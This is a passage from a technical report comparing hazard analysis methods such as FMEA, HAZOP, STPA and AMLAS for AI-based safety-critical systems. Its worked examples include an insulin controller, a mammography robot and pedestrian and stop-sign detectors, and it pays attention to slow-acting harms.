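The insulin controller has four main flows: the glucose reading, the forecast, the dose command and the insulin itself. Five guide words (no, more, less, late and reverse) therefore give 20 combinations. Some make no sense, since the pump can't take insulin out of the body. These are some that do:

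| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose reading | No | No reading arrives | Controller cannot see glucose falling | Return to the basal rate after 20 minutes |
| Glucose reading | Late | An old reading arrives and looks current | Dose for a level that has passed | Check when the sensor took it |
| Forecast | Reverse | Forecast rises while glucose falls | Overdose | Give no extra insulin while the two disagree |
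| Forecast | Less | Forecast is lower than the glucose that follows | Too little insulin | Compare forecasts with later readings |
| Dose command | More | Command is ten times too large | Severe overdose | Fixed maximum dose in the pump |
| Insulin | Less | Some insulin leaks at the skin | High glucose | Alarm when glucose does not respond |

The "late" row exposes a gap in the 20-minute rule for lost sensor signals. After a long signal loss, the sensor might send its stored readings in one batch, and the controller might treat a 40-minute-old reading as proof that the signal is back. The sensor, radio and controller would all be working as designed, so an FMEA could easily miss this problem. The requirement is, "The controller must treat a glucose reading as missing if the sensor took it more than 20 minutes ago, whenever it arrives."

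HAZOP comes closer than FMEA to finding the slow-acting hazard, because a team that combines "less" with "forecast" has to discuss a forecast that is too low. But "less" doesn't specify how much lower, so people naturally think of a large error, agree that the sensor will soon show high glucose and the controller will correct it, and move on. The team also has to write down the design intent before it can recognise a deviation. If the intent is only that each forecast is within 15% of the true value, a steady error of 12.5% isn't a deviation, but it becomes one if the intent also requires forecasts to be right on average.

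None of the guide words in Guiochet's list covers how long a deviation lasts. "Early", "late", "before" and "after" describe when something happens. The team can get around this by treating duration as a parameter, so that "more duration" combined with "forecast slightly low" describes the hazard exactly. But someone has to think of adding it, and Guiochet warns that HAZOP has no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field.

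Extra parameters also make the study longer. In Guiochet's analysis of a robotic walker that helps patients stand up, one task with nine conditions and six guide words gave 54 possible deviations to discuss. If the team is tired when it reaches "forecast slightly low for a year", it may not give that deviation much attention.

### STPA: when would a command be unsafe?

Some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on its legs were known to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

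STPA treats such accidents as failures of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. For the insulin controller, these could be death or injury from low glucose, ketoacidosis, and long-term damage to the eyes, nerves, kidneys and heart. It then names the system states that lead to them:

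- The user has more active insulin than is safe at their glucose level.
- The user has so little insulin that ketones build up.
- The user's glucose is above target on average over months.

A team could easily leave out the third state. *KnowSafe* (2023) defines the hazardous states of an artificial pancreas as glucose above 180 mg/dL or below 70 mg/dL at a single moment. A team that used only these limits would not count an average of 160 as hazardous. The user in the example would cross 180 after some meals, but so would many people whose controllers work well.

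**The control structure.** Next, the team draws who controls what, and what each controller learns in return. For the insulin controller this could be:

- The clinic sets the glucose target and dose limits, and sees a report every three months.
- The user enters meals and can pause the device, and sees glucose, past doses and alarms.
- The dosing controller commands the pump, and receives sensor readings, forecasts and confirmations of delivery.
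- The pump delivers insulin to the body, whose glucose the sensor measures.

The team then identifies **unsafe control actions** by asking when each command would lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities: someone does not give the command, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or gives it for the wrong duration. The team records the hazard that each unsafe action would lead to, so that the link can be traced later. It does not look for causes or check for existing safeguards at this stage.

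The fourth column below inverts the second. If an action is unsafe in some situation, the constraint is that the controller must not take it in that situation.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Controller gives no insulin for hours while glucose is high | Ketones build up | Controller must not withhold all insulin while glucose stays high |
| Given wrongly | Controller commands insulin while glucose is below 70 mg/dL | Too much active insulin | Controller must not command insulin below 70 mg/dL |
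| Wrong time or order | Pump delivers a delayed meal dose after automatic doses have covered the meal | Too much active insulin | Pump must not deliver a meal dose late |
| Wrong duration | Controller keeps insulin stopped long after glucose has recovered | Ketones build up | Controller must restart insulin after recovery |
| Wrong duration | Controller gives slightly too little insulin for months | High average glucose | Controller must not keep giving too little |

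The last row describes the slow-acting hazard. The question about duration gives the team a place to record it, which neither FMEA nor the usual HAZOP guide words do. But an analyst could just as easily treat each five-minute dose as a separate command. A single dose has no meaningful duration, so the analyst would write "not applicable" and miss the hazard.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller doesn't correct the months of underdosing because it relies on the forecast, and nothing compares the forecast with the glucose reading half an hour later. The clinic could lower the target to compensate, but it can't see the problem if its report lists only alarms and severe lows. A fuller diagram would also include the developers who retrain the predictor, since their changes could introduce the forecasting error.

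Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking because pilots were missing feedback. In a real aircraft, the nose dips slightly as the aircraft comes to a stop, and the pilot feels it. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The better solution was to change the software so that pilots got the missing feedback, because stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom. The equivalent for the insulin controller is to check old forecasts against later readings and put average glucose in the clinic's report.

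STPA does not find such hazards automatically. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to an insulin controller based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. It analysed four control actions and found 17 ways they could be unsafe, most involving too much or too little insulin. Examples include an oversized dose, a delayed dose and wrong decisions caused by inaccurate sensor data. The last example is close to the slow-acting hazard, but it does not specify how large the sensor error is or how long it lasts.

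### From an unsafe action to a rule that software can check

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, turned unsafe control actions into rules for a monitor, a small program that watches the controller and stops unsafe commands. They define an action *u* at time *t* as unsafe if it first moves the system into a state from which it will become hazardous unless something corrects it, and the system then reaches a hazardous state at a time *t′* where

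*t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + *T*.

*T* is the period during which the action can still affect the patient. Each rule then has the form

always (condition 1 and condition 2 and … ⇒ not *u*).

In the simplest case, the condition is "glucose is below 70 mg/dL" and *u* is "deliver insulin". In practice the conditions also include rates of change, and the monitor learns its thresholds for each patient from simulated data with deliberately added faults. In simulations with 20 patient profiles, the monitor prevented hazards in 54% of cases. It did this without access to the controller's internals, which is an advantage when part of the controller is a neural network.

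But the definition almost rules out slow-acting hazards. For insulin, *T* is only a few hours, while kidney disease takes years to develop. No single dose that leaves the user at 160 mg/dL instead of 140 leads to a hazardous state within *T*. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the sensor data are free of faults or that something else protects them. If the sensor read 20 mg/dL too low, the monitor would use the same wrong glucose value as the controller.

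### The finished requirements

The constraints from STPA and some of the actions from the other tables need numbers before anyone can test them. The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the 20 minutes, and a real team would have to justify them with clinical evidence.

| Requirement | Hazard | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The pump must deliver each dose command at most once, however many times it receives it. | Overdose | FMEA |
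| The controller must treat a glucose reading as missing if the sensor took it more than 20 minutes ago, whenever it arrives. | Overdose | HAZOP |
| While the sensor shows less than 70 mg/dL, the controller must not command any insulin. | Overdose | STPA |
| The pump must cancel a meal dose that it has not started within 10 minutes, and tell the user. | Overdose | STPA |
| After an automatic stop, once the sensor has shown more than 100 mg/dL for 15 minutes, the controller must resume at least the basal rate or alert the user. | Severe lack of insulin | STPA |
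| If forecasts over 14 days average more than 5 mg/dL below the readings that followed them, the controller must correct for the error and report it to the manufacturer. | Mild underdosing | HAZOP and STPA |
| If the user's glucose averages more than 155 mg/dL over 14 days, the next clinic report must show it. | Mild underdosing | STPA |

The team also has to read the requirements together. Suppose the sensor shows 65 mg/dL, the controller stops all insulin, and then the signal drops out. After 20 minutes, the rule for lost signals allows the basal rate, which could restart insulin while the user's glucose is still low. Keeping insulin off indefinitely would also be dangerous, because ketones would eventually build up. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the team needs a further rule for how long insulin stays off without a signal.

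Both requirements for mild underdosing rely on the sensor, so if it reads low by the same amount as the predictor, the forecasts will match the readings and the average will look fine. A finger-prick or a laboratory HbA1c test could reveal the error because neither depends on the sensor.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that FMEA, HAZOP and similar older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. This is a strong claim from the people who developed and teach STPA, and the evidence they cite is largely presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Qi and colleagues, who chose to build on HAZOP, consider it easier to carry out and clearer to communicate. The insulin example is consistent with a weaker version of the STPA claim. The slow-acting hazard fit naturally into the STPA analysis, but only because the team had included long-term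 damage among the losses at the start.

### HAZOP for learned components

In the tables above, the predictor is a single component. A HAZOP team can record that its forecast is too low, but it has no valves or wires to inspect for a cause. Qi and colleagues address this by dividing the analysis into three levels. At the system level, the team studies hardware, users and data flows in the ordinary way. At the machine learning lifecycle level, the elements are the steps in building and deploying the model, such as collecting and labelling data and choosing settings. At the inner level, the elements are the layers of the network, or blocks of layers in a large network.

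A deviation at the two lower levels cannot hurt anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call it a latent hazard. They give some guide words new meanings. "Less", which meant too little of a substance in a chemical plant, now means less data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They also add the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has changed).

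Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. At the system level, "no" combined with "action" leads to an erratic path, because a robot that does nothing drifts with the current. At the lifecycle level, "wrong" combined with "label" leads to low prediction accuracy. The suggested remedies include checking the labels and keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X". The reliability requirement is incomplete until someone replaces X with a number.

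The lifecycle level would help with the slow-acting hazard. Suppose the team combines "wrong" with "label" for the glucose predictor. The labels are later sensor readings, and some may be falsely low because the user slept on the sensor. If the training data contain many of these readings, the predictor could learn to forecast low values at night, and the controller would hold back insulin that the user needs. The team could then require the developers to remove or correct such readings before training. It would have trouble finding this cause if it examined only the finished predictor.

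The method could also miss it. Qi and colleagues use "low prediction accuracy" as a latent hazard, which does not distinguish forecasts that are always low from forecasts scattered evenly around the truth. They also assume that problems are easier to fix at a higher level, so a team may stop once it has found and mitigated all the hazards there. For the insulin controller, a team could decide that a maximum dose is enough protection against bad forecasts and never look at the labels, even though a maximum dose would not prevent underdosing.

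Linking the levels is the least developed part of the method. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same or similar guide words at different levels, but they acknowledge that experts may describe the same cause in different words. They also sketch a probability network that connects threats, causes and mitigations, but they use only illustrative probabilities and call its practical use an open challenge. The published example covers only the robot's perception, although the robot also uses learning to plan its movements.

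### What the analysis added for a mammography robot

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, show how much a hazard analysis can change requirements that experts have already written. Their MammoBot is a research prototype that uses two robotic arms to support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients during the X-ray without being exposed to radiation themselves.

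The researchers worked out an eight-step procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. From this procedure they wrote 19 requirements: nine about the robot's functions, seven about safety and three about communication with people. They analysed the hazards after writing these requirements.

The team first applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to every step of the procedure. SHARD uses five guide words: omission, commission (doing something without a valid trigger), early, late and value. The team then used STPA, but only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. For example, the radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient is stable, or the patient might move before the robot has returned to a safe position.

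The analysis led the team to change all 19 original requirements and add eight new ones. SHARD alone accounted for ten of the changes, STPA alone for four, and the two together for five. Of the new requirements, three came from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. These are some examples:

| Original requirement | What the analysis added |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second | Respond only after all safety checks are complete, and start counting the second then |
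| Detect fatigue or discomfort with pressure or motion sensors | Check the patient's wellbeing before each exposure and major move, with the radiographer's confirmation |
| Maintain the required posture during X-rays | Enable the X-ray only when posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready |
| None | Require more than one confirmation before moving, taking an X-ray or releasing the patient |
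| None | After an interruption or unexpected movement, check posture, path and readiness again |

Most of the original requirements describe what the robot can do, and most of the additions specify when it may do it. The change to the response time is an example, because a robot that obeys within a second is dangerous if the command comes too early. The initial requirements left out many of these conditions even though radiographers and roboticists had helped to write the procedure.

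Stefanakos and colleagues call the new requirements concrete and testable, but several lack numbers. The robot must wait for a "minimum" time before it assists the patient's posture, and for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient moves, but neither requirement includes a duration. The study is also based on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, because no clinic uses the robot yet. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore present the requirements as a starting point for testing and do not claim that the requirements guarantee safety.

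None of the 27 requirements limits the number of X-rays in one visit. If an image is not good enough, the procedure repeats from the positioning step. The radiation from one image is small, but it adds up over retakes, and any cancer it caused would appear years later. A retake is a deliberate exposure at the right moment with the right settings, so none of SHARD's five guide words would lead a team to question it.

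## How does a requirement on the whole system become one that a learned model can be tested against?

"The vehicle must not hit pedestrians" is a requirement on a whole car. Engineers can test the car by driving it towards dummies, but they can't test the car's pedestrian-detection neural network this way, because it only takes in a camera image and outputs boxes with labels such as "pedestrian". When they test the network alone, they can measure only how often those boxes are wrong. They therefore have to work out how often, and in what ways, the network can be wrong before the car becomes dangerous. They write the answer as a model-level requirement, a safety requirement on the learned component alone, stated so that data and tests can show whether the component meets it.

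The model's requirements also have to specify the test data. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in sunny pictures may miss half of them in fog, so an error rate means little without a description of the images used to measure it.

### From an accident budget to an error rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a requirement for a learned component that detects no-entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system alerts the crew if they are heading into a restricted area. The pilots also watch for signs, so the safety assessment treats a missing alert as a minor failure. Civil aviation rules allow a minor failure a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After dividing this probability among the parts of the system and accounting for two signs per flight, the assessment allows the learned component to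 miss a sign with a probability of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The network gets several chances at each sign. It processes 12 images in quick succession, and simple software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six of them. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, then

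P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This probability reaches the budget when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which by the same formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A budget of two failures in 10,000 has become a network that may miss one image in ten.

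Pai also calculates how much data a test needs. For the measured miss rate to be within *ε* of the true one, except with probability *δ*, the number of samples must be at least

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

He chooses *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, which gives 26,393 independent samples.

Both results depend heavily on the images being independent. Twelve pictures of the same sign look much alike, and if low sun hides the sign in one of them, it probably hides it in the others. In an extreme case, a network might miss one sign in ten in every picture and never miss the others. Its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, so it would pass, but the component would fail on one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts. For the same reason, 26,393 pictures of a few hundred signs would not be 26,393 independent samples.

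### The requirements stage of AMLAS

Pai starts from a budget that someone else has already given to the component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a more general process for deriving the model's requirements from the system's and recording why each step is justified. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into six stages. The first two produce the requirements, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

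The main inputs to the first stage are the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the learned component. Engineers use these to decide what the component must do for the system to be safe. They write the requirement without mentioning machine learning, so it could also apply to a conventional program. They also consider what else could catch the component's mistakes. If a radar also detects pedestrians, or a doctor checks every scan, the component may not need to perform as well, although engineers should allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

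In the second stage, engineers translate the result into something they can measure on a model. They always need two types of requirement:

- **Performance requirements** limit the model's errors. For example, it must place an object within five pixels of its actual position.
- **Robustness requirements** specify the conditions in which the model must still perform well. For example, it must detect a person in any pose and across a defined range of lighting.

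The performance measure has to reflect how dangerous each error is. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70, yet an ordinary accuracy score counts both errors equally. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they manage to write down. For example, the people who label the training images need a definition of a pedestrian, which a human driver can do without.

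Engineers then validate the requirements by checking that a model that met them would make the system safe. They can ask domain experts to review the documents, or run a simulation with a component that meets the requirements exactly. For instance, they could simulate a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of five and see whether the car still stops in time. If the misses came in a row and the simulated car hit the pedestrian, they would know before training a model that the requirement was too loose.

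The stage ends with a written argument whose top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the component. Two claims support this one. The first is that the model-level requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the validation results are the evidence for it. The second is that the model meets the model-level requirements. This claim is divided into performance and robustness, each supported by test results.

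The link to the original hazard is weaker because AMLAS assumes that the system safety process has identified the right requirements. This division of labour is reasonable because a team working on one component can't redo the hazard analysis for a whole car. But as with ISO 14971, the team could follow every step and still overlook a slow-acting hazard.

Several groups have applied the AMLAS process. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and requirements was a major challenge, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS, which they designed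 mainly for models such as image classifiers rather than large language models.

### Pedestrian detection at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) traces one requirement from the car to the data. The example is a self-driving car with a camera that takes 30 images per second. Its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself, is UK roads in daylight and in variable weather. The starting requirement is that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

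The object detector must therefore identify pedestrians on or within a metre of the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, because the next component ignores changes that last only a single frame. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs to stop comfortably if it slows by 20 km/h each second. But such a car would stop in three seconds after about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time only if it did not brake. The error is on the safe side, and some of the extra distance could allow for a delay before braking, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not give that reason. If they had not stated their assumptions, a reviewer could not have found the discrepancy.

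They then wrote 14 requirements for the data. Some follow directly from the limits on the detector. For example, each hand-drawn box around a pedestrian in the training and test images must contain the whole pedestrian. If the box left out an arm, the detector could seem to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it did not. The box must also be no more than 10% larger than necessary, because a detector trained on oversized boxes would treat empty road as occupied.

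Finally, they trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and compared the data and the network with the requirements. These are the main results:

| Requirement | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians from 50 m | Unclear | Miss rate of 29.03%, with no limit to compare it with |
| Miss a pedestrian in at most 1 frame in 5 | Unknown | No software to test the detector on video sequences |
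| Work throughout the operational design domain | Unknown | Images from only five locations, mostly from one |
| Work despite defined component failures | Unknown | No images from worn or scratched cameras |
| Data show UK types of crossing | No | No UK locations, and no pelican crossings |
| Data show the pedestrians found on UK roads | No | No people with disabilities, and too little variety in skin colour and ethnicity |
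| Image format and camera position match the car's | Yes | Similar resolution and almost the same position |
| Data cover the range of weather and pedestrians | Partly | Rain and snow, but no fog and nobody running |
| Data cover the range of distances | No | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| Data include the effects of component failures | No | No such images |
| Labels are accurate | Unknown | No information on how anyone checked them |

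The only requirements clearly met concern the camera. The miss rate of 29.03% is a log-average, which combines the detector's miss rates at several settings, from few false alarms to many. It can't be compared with the one-in-five limit, although it is higher, because it covers all pedestrians in separate images, whereas the limit applies to one pedestrian followed through a video.

The breakdown by size is more useful. The miss rate was 7.96% for pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall with nothing in front of them, but 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was probably worst at about the distance where the car has to decide whether to stop. The data also contained few pedestrians that far away.

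Gauerhof and colleagues expected a public dataset to fall short, and they use the results to demonstrate what explicit requirements can reveal. A developer without those requirements might have reported a miss rate of 29% and tried to lower it by training on more images of nearby pedestrians.

### How people write these requirements

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed published research on requirements like these. They did not interview companies, so their survey is a better guide to what researchers propose than to what industry does. Most of the research they found treats the learned component in isolation, which makes it hard to connect a model's error rate to an accident. They also criticise AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to develop, for explaining what engineers need to demonstrate without giving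 a detailed method for writing the requirements.

Nobody can fully specify a concept such as "pedestrian", so developers leave much of the definition to the people who label the data, and those people are not consistent. In one experiment that the survey describes, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. One response is partial specification, in which engineers write down the properties they can define and rely on examples for the rest.

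Robustness also has no agreed definition. Researchers often study one aspect of it, such as robustness to image noise or deliberate attacks, without considering where the system will operate. One group proposed using human drivers as the standard, so that a model should recognise an object in a distorted image if a person still can.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical ways to trace a requirement through to a model's behaviour. Retraining makes this harder because it changes the behaviour while the requirement stays the same. Common metrics can also mislead. Recall, for example, is the share of real objects that the model finds. A detector could find 99% of pedestrians and still be unsafe if the 1% it misses are mainly people who step out from behind parked cars.

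A follow-up, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), proposes a template for requirements on a learned component, with fields for the context, the condition, the metric, the limit, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence. The paper applies the template to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The car must stay within a safe area of the road, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. To achieve this, its estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The resulting requirements for the network that detects lane markings are an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision (the share of detections that are correct) above 0.995.

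Every number in this chain has a written reason, but some of the reasons are weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues derived a required accuracy of 0.973 from a model of how errors build up from frame to frame. After considering other safeguards and test results, they lowered it to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, but they do not show how they arrived at that figure. They also limit the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres, although mean squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate. The table that links the requirements shows where this limit came from, but a reviewer still has to check the units.

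### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop sign

Car makers now have an international specification for this work, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains it for BSI, the UK's standards body. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption or critical scenario, or a known cause of poor performance. They must also justify why the refined requirements are sufficient and give every test case a pass/fail criterion. To meet the rule on test cases, Gauerhof and colleagues would have needed to set a limit for their miss rate.

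Hawkins uses the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. His chain of requirements looks roughly like this:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 m; rarely report one that isn't there; place it within 1.2 m of its true position |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in defined ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign |
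| Data | Images like those from the car's own camera; UK signs only; boxes that contain the whole sign; equal numbers of each sign; every workable combination of conditions |

He doesn't specify how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, so a reader can't check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, allow false stop signs in less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate would mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the next component has to ignore isolated detections.

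Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the position of the boxes into a single score. This makes models easy to compare, but a model could reach 0.90 by avoiding false detections while missing more signs than the component requirement allows. Hawkins acknowledges that engineers must justify the threshold against all three component requirements. For position, they would have to calculate real distances from the video images and compare them with the 1.2-metre limit. He describes this check but doesn't report its result.

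The example used about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 types of sign. The developers removed signs that do not exist in the UK and generated synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain. For the final tests, people outside the development team assembled a separate set with extra difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reached 0.5. Paterson and colleagues note that this is good enough only if haze at 0.5 is thicker than the fog the car will normally meet, which somebody would have to check by relating the haze level to real visibility.

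ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space where the AI system does not meet its requirements. If the system falls short in thick fog, for example, the engineers responsible for the whole car can add another safeguard or prevent the car from driving itself in those conditions.

### What the translation loses

In all these examples, the model is judged over a very short time. Gauerhof and colleagues scored separate images, and Pai's calculation covers 12 images. The lane requirement covers 143 frames, probably about 1.4 seconds, since Shahbeigi and colleagues seem to equate 94 frames with 0.94 seconds. This makes sense for a car or an aircraft on the ground, because a crash follows within seconds of the error.

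The translation also assumes that the system can tolerate small or isolated errors. Pai's software confirms a sign even if the network misses it in six images, and once the crew has the alert, those misses no longer matter. When a hazard acts slowly, however, the tolerated errors can accumulate and cause harm.

For example, the insulin controller's glucose predictor would pass a 15% limit on average error even if its forecasts were always 12.5% too low, as the FMEA example showed. A robustness requirement covering night-time, exercise and teenage users would not catch the problem if the forecasts were equally low in all three cases, and more test data would only make the engineers more certain that the average error was 12.5%.

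The template by Shahbeigi and colleagues at least lets engineers specify a longer period. With a reading every five minutes, two weeks of forecasts would be 4,032 inputs instead of 143. But engineers would choose the longer period only if the hazard analysis gave them a reason to. Otherwise they would probably score each forecast separately, as developers usually do.

Monitoring after release can miss the same problem. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks a running model against its existing requirements, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that call the requirements themselves into question. If the requirement covers one forecast at a time, online monitoring will keep passing the biased predictor. Offline monitoring is more likely to catch the bias, because people can look at what happened to users and reconsider the hazards. For example, the deployment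 of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that the system could classify a sample correctly as cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included that possibility, so the team had to re-evaluate the analysis.

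## How well does hazard analysis find the harms of AI products?

The team behind the prostate cancer system learned only after deployment that it had missed a hazard. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the hazard lists that teams wrote before release with the harms people later suffered. The evidence on AI products is weaker. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that outside fields such as self-driving cars, researchers have mostly just discussed how developers could use hazard analysis. The main exceptions are worked examples, which can show what kinds of harm a method finds but not how many it misses.

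### STPA on three AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* gives the most detailed worked example. Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three systems: the insulin controller based on reinforcement learning, a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and the text-to-image generators that some artists use to draw storyboards. They then wrote PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for other analysts.

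Rismani led all three analyses, and the co-authors commented on them. For the sepsis model, Rismani met the developers and worked mainly from a published paper. For the insulin controller, Rismani met two reinforcement learning researchers regularly over several months. The image generator analysis used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and people who develop such models. Rismani then checked the resulting hazards against published research and with experts.

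Many of the problems lay outside the models. Rismani found 47 unsafe control actions for the image generators: 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its safety filters, and nine in the artist's own use. For example, the AI ethics team might deliver its filtering rules too late, so the product team would launch with old filters. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one. If hospital policy requires doctors to act on every alert, the model in effect controls the doctors, and the control diagram has to show this.

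PHASE also includes causes in which safeguards don't keep up after developers retrain a model or people start using it for something new. STPA for older machines seldom covers this kind of cause. An analyst who expects it can plan to repeat the analysis after such changes, which is especially useful in iterative development.

The results for slow-acting hazards are mixed. The analysis of the image generators found that filters based on English words could affect how language changes. As far as the researchers know, nobody had recognised this before. Any such effect would take years, and no single picture would look like a failure.

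In the insulin controller analysis, the two device hazards are a dose that is too large or too small "at a given time". Long-term health appears only in the last step of STPA, among the possible causes of a wrong dose. One such cause is a badly designed reward, which could lead the software to favour quick falls in glucose over the patient's long-term health. This is a real slow-acting harm, but a team that turned the two hazards into constraints would get two rules about single doses and none about years of high glucose.

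The PHASE guideline limits the number of losses and hazards, which may contribute to such omissions. It recommends four to six losses, never more than ten, and two to six hazards to start with. These limits keep the work manageable, but they also leave less room for specific harms such as kidney disease. The insulin analysis had four losses: life or injury, quality of life, efficiency, and money. Kidney disease fits under the first, but the word "injury" would not prompt an analyst to think of it.

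The researchers taught PHASE to students in a graduate course, presented it at workshops, and improved its wording after feedback. They don't report how many hazards the students found or missed, so it is unclear how well the guideline works for people who didn't write it.

### Why developers seldom do hazard analysis

Hong and colleagues give two main reasons. First, hazard analysis takes a lot of work and paperwork, which is hard to fit into a schedule of continuous releases. Second, the job often falls to software developers or model builders who have no training in safety engineering.

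In the image generator study, Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on STPA for each of the three stages, in addition to the interviews and the workshop. This is little time for a company that spends years on an insulin pump, but a team that releases a new version of an app every week would struggle to repeat the work for each release. *From Silos to Systems* also mentions a lack of incentives, money and staff, and describes a reviewer who doesn't have time to check a dataset before the launch date.

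Developers therefore tend to use lighter methods, such as impact assessment templates, brainstorming workshops, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The same two reasons probably explain much of their appeal. A workshop needs no control diagram or trained analyst, and a red-teamer who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice provides developers with a specific example to fix.

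These methods also find things that an analyst at a desk could miss. Red-teaming tests how a model reacts to hostile or unusual inputs, and research with affected communities can uncover harms that technical tests overlook. But Hong and colleagues think that brainstorming mostly finds fairly obvious harms related to a product's main purpose, and barely examines how the product's parts work together. Red-teamers who test a chatbot for an afternoon also can't observe how talking to it every night for a year affects someone.

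### What a language model found in a hiking app

Hong and colleagues propose saving time by having a language model do much of the writing while people make the important decisions. They tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They deliberately chose an everyday product that seems harmless.

The model first listed everyone the app might affect, including indirectly, such as local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. It then listed what each group valued, turned those values into losses, and suggested hazards that could lead to each loss. The lists grew quickly and then shrank as the researchers made choices:

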